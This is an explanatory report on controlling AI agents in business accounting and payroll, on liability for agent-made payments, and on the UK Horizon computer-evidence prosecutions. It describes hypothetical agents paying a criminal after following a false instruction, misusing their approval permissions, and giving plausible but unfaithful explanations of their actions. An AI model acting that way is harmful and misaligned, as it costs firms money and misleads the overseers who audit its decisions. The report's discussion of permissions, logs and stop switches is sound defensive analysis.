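Smaller listed companies are exempt from part of section 404. Under thresholds the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) set in 2020, a company does not need an auditor's opinion on its controls if its publicly held shares are worth less than $75 million, or less than $700 million if its revenue is below $100 million. Many newly listed companies are also exempt for up to five years. Their managers still have to assess the controls themselves, usually from the second annual report onwards.

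Private firms such as Wexley have no such duty. A bank that lends to Wexley may ask for audited accounts. The auditor would then study Wexley's controls to plan the audit, but would not give an opinion on them. Many small firms have no audit, so they may never hear that one person, or one agent, can both add a supplier and pay it.

Even at a listed company, section 404 protects investors, not staff or suppliers. If the company earns $200 million a year, an auditor might treat errors below about $10 million as too small to matter to investors. An overtime mistake that costs 120 workers a combined $21,600 a quarter would fall far below that threshold. The workers would have to rely on employment law and on somebody noticing the error on a payslip.

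Agents could also improve controls at small firms. A firm with one bookkeeper can't separate duties, because the same person enters the bills, pays them and reconciles the bank account. An agent with read-only access could compare the account number on every payment with the one used earlier for that supplier and report any differences to the owner. This works only if the bookkeeper can't change the agent's instructions and the report goes directly to the owner. This check is probably the safest use of an agent in a small firm's accounts, and it needs only the lowest level of authority.

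### Permissions, records and stop switches

Software companies now sell tools for controlling agents. With most of these tools, the customer gives each agent its own account, so the log shows which agent acted. The customer then lists what the account may do, and the software checks each action against the list before carrying it out. Workday customers manage their agents through a registry, and *Zone & Co Introduces AgentHQ* (O'Bannon, 2026) describes a similar product for agents in ERP systems. Finance staff can configure, monitor and stop the agents without going through the IT department.

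A permission list is the strongest of these protections because it doesn't depend on the agent's judgment, but it can't stop the agent from using a permission badly. For example, an agent allowed to approve bills up to $5,000 can still approve a $4,100 bill that it should have rejected.

COSO recommends that companies using AI for high-stakes work keep records of its instructions, outputs, model version, settings and plugins. Wexley would need all of these to investigate a wrong payment, because the accounting log shows only that the payment happened. Even a full record may not let anyone repeat the decision, because the model may answer differently the second time or the vendor may have withdrawn it. The agent's explanation of the payment is also weak evidence, since a model can give a plausible reason that had no effect on what it did.

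A stop switch works only if somebody uses it in time. Suppose Wexley's agent releases 80 payments in four minutes and the manager reads an alert ten minutes later. The switch can then stop only later payments, because those 80 have already gone out. Holding every payment for an hour after the agent releases it would give the manager time to act.

Independent evidence that these tools work in finance departments is hard to find. O'Bannon's article is a product announcement, so it shows that such controls are on sale but not how well they work. Anthropic found that 80% of tool calls came from agents with at least one safeguard, but that figure does not measure what the safeguards prevent.

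Customers could use SOC 1 reports to check a vendor's controls over its AI agents. Payroll companies commonly hire an independent auditor to test their controls and give customers the results in a SOC 1 report. Listed companies that outsource payroll use these reports as evidence for section 404. A customer should ask whether the report covers the vendor's AI agents. If it does, the auditor should have tested whether an agent could exceed its permissions and how long staff took to stop it.

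### Who pays when an agent gets it wrong

*Work Agents* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI systems that do office work, defines delegated work as work for which the agent is "accountable for the result". That definition may suit a benchmark, but an agent has no money and can't be sued. Under American law, a legal agent must be a person or an organization, and a program is a tool of whoever uses it. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which nearly every state has adopted, also allows programs to form contracts that no person has reviewed. If a company's agent accepts a supplier's new price, the company is probably bound by it.

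In the best-known ruling on the point, a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia ordered Air Canada in February 2024 to pay a customer about C$650 in damages after the chatbot on its website gave wrong advice about fares for bereaved travelers. The tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The ruling binds no other court and involved customer service. There are still no rulings on accounting or payroll agents, and the court in the Mobley lawsuit over hiring software has so far decided only that a vendor can share an employer's liability for discrimination.

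Suppose Wexley owes the steel supplier $40,000 and an agent sends the money to a criminal's account instead. Wexley normally still owes the supplier, although American courts have sometimes put such losses on whichever side could more easily have prevented the fraud. That might be the supplier if a criminal had broken into its email. Wexley could also try to recover the money from four other parties.

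| Party | When it might pay | What usually limits the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Software vendor | A defect in its agent caused the payment | A cap in the contract and conditions on any guarantee |
| Accounting firm | It ran the agent carelessly | Proof of negligence, and often a cap in its engagement letter |
| Bank | It ignored an agreed security procedure | The agent's login was valid |
| Insurer | The policy covers this kind of fraud | Low limits, and wording that assumes a person was deceived |

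Contracts for business software commonly limit the vendor's liability to the fees the customer paid over the previous year. Under such a cap, if Wexley pays $250 a month, it could recover at most $3,000, or 7.5% of its loss. Vendors' specific guarantees, such as Intuit's for payroll taxes, are also narrow. The European Union's new product liability rules, which apply from December 9, 2026, treat software as a product but compensate individuals, not companies.

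An accounting firm is liable if it fell below the standard of a competent accountant. One careless instruction to an agent can affect all the firm's clients at once. If the same instruction cost 80 clients $50,000 each, the claims would total $4 million. A firm with $1 million of insurance and few other assets could pay each client only about $12,500.

When an agent sends a wire it shouldn't have, the bank is the party least likely to bear the loss. Under US state law on wire transfers, a bank that follows a reasonable security procedure agreed with the customer can usually treat the order as the customer's own, and an agent with a valid login passes that procedure. The receiving bank may also rely on the account number alone, even if the order names someone else, as long as it doesn't know about the mismatch.

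Business crime insurance often covers employee theft, hacking and deception of staff separately, with a lower limit for deception. When an agent follows a false instruction, the loss involves neither employee theft nor hacking, and an insurer could argue that no staff member was deceived. A firm should have its insurer confirm in writing whether it covers such losses before letting an agent make payments.

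The employer usually bears most of the loss, however the agent entered the firm, and the same is true of payroll taxes. The employer therefore has a strong reason to control the agent, while the vendor, often the only party able to fix it, has a much weaker one. Higher liability caps for errors that start with the vendor would partly correct this. An employer can also try to pass the loss to an employee named in the log.

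### The Horizon prosecutions

Self-employed subpostmasters run most British post offices. From 1999 they kept their accounts on Horizon, a system supplied by the Japanese company Fujitsu. For 16 years, when Horizon showed more cash than there was in the till, the Post Office held the subpostmaster responsible for the difference. Many repaid money that had never been missing. The Post Office prosecuted others itself.

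The Law Gazette reports that courts convicted more than 900 subpostmasters of theft, fraud and false accounting between 1999 and 2015. BCS, the professional body for computing, gives more than 900 as the number prosecuted, which seems likelier because not every prosecution ends in a conviction. The Justice Gap's *‘Swift review’ needed of computer evidence* gives a figure of more than 700, which probably counts only the Post Office's own cases. The Department for Work and Pensions prosecuted about 100 subpostmasters for benefit fraud with the Post Office's support. Computer Weekly's *‘It beggars belief’ as DWP ‘drags its heels’ over subpostmaster prosecutions reviews* (2026) reports frustration at how slowly the department is reviewing those cases.

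The law on computer evidence helped the prosecutors. Until 2000, anyone in England and Wales who relied on a computer's records in court had to show that the computer had been working properly and that there were no reasonable grounds to think misuse had made the records inaccurate. Global Relay's *Pressure grows to rethink UK legal stance on computer evidence* reports that in 1995 the Post Office wrote to the Law Commission, the body that reviews English law, about its difficulties with this rule. The commission recommended repeal two years later. Since 2000, courts have presumed that a computer was working correctly unless there is evidence that it was not. The Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) explains that if a defendant produces such evidence, the prosecution has to prove that the computer was reliable.

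Defendants may be unable to get the evidence they need to rebut the presumption that a computer was working correctly. Suppose Horizon recorded a £5,000 delivery of cash twice. The subpostmaster would see only that the till was £5,000 short. Fujitsu held the fault records, and its staff could alter a branch's accounts remotely without the subpostmaster knowing. Computer Weekly's *The Data Bill* makes the general point that the presumption can be rebutted only with evidence that is unlikely to be available without access to the system.

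The Ministry of Justice has reasonably replied, in comments reported by BCS, that the convictions resulted from deliberate failures to examine and disclose evidence, which a different presumption might not have prevented. The old rule was also weaker than it sounds, because courts accepted testimony from witnesses who were merely familiar with the computer. Still, if prosecutors had been required to show that Horizon worked, they would at least have had to ask Fujitsu whether it did.

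Reform has been slow. The ministry asked for evidence in early 2025 and proposed distinguishing what software generates, such as Horizon's balances, from what a device only records, such as text messages. In March 2026 members of the House of Lords proposed abolishing the presumption. Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026) records that they withdrew the amendment after the government offered to change the rules of criminal procedure instead. Lord Arbuthnot, who has long campaigned for the subpostmasters, cited a letter from the minister saying that France, Germany and India have stricter rules, and said their courts still function.

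According to the Criminal Procedure Rule Committee's *Meeting on Friday 1st May, 2026* (2026), members worried about having to prove that a computer worked in every case that uses its output. The concern is fair because computers produce evidence in nearly every trial. The committee approved a draft for ministers to discuss with the peers. In June it made *The Criminal Procedure (Amendment) (No. 2) Rules 2026*, which mostly took effect on October 5 and leave the part on hearsay evidence unchanged.

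The Post Office is still defending its old records by opposing the first appeal over Capture, a floppy-disk accounting program that predates Horizon. However, Computer Weekly's *Post Office Capture appeal objections not 'right, just or fair'* (2026) reports that an influential group sees a "clear case" that the convictions are unsafe. Lord Beamish told the Lords that the Post Office had spent more than £100 million defending Horizon (Parallel Parliament).

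The United States has not settled the question either. A proposed federal rule of evidence, Rule 707, would hold some machine-generated evidence to the reliability test for expert witnesses. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules' *Report to the Standing Committee* (May 2026) recommended no action for now, and the committee plans to study a revised version of the rule.

Horizon was ordinary accounting software. An agent would make some of Horizon's problems worse, because an agent may not repeat a mistake, whereas a fault in a fixed program can be reproduced once somebody finds it. The ministry's proposed distinction would help in one respect, because in the welder's case it would treat the text about dialysis as a recording and the agent's absence code as software-generated evidence that a court should test. But the reform covers only criminal trials, and most disputes over pay, discipline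 or missing money never reach one.

Suppose Wexley pays $9,000 to a fake supplier, and the log shows that the clerk added the supplier. The clerk says the agent did it. To prove that, the clerk would need the agent's instructions, the invoice it had read and a record of its actions that afternoon. Wexley holds some of these and the vendor holds the rest, and each has a reason to blame the clerk. Baroness Kidron raised this problem in the Lords debate when she asked how people can make their case without access to the system that produced the evidence. Wexley could address it in advance by giving the agent its own account, requiring the vendor to keep full records for several years, and promising a copy to any employee Wexley accuses.
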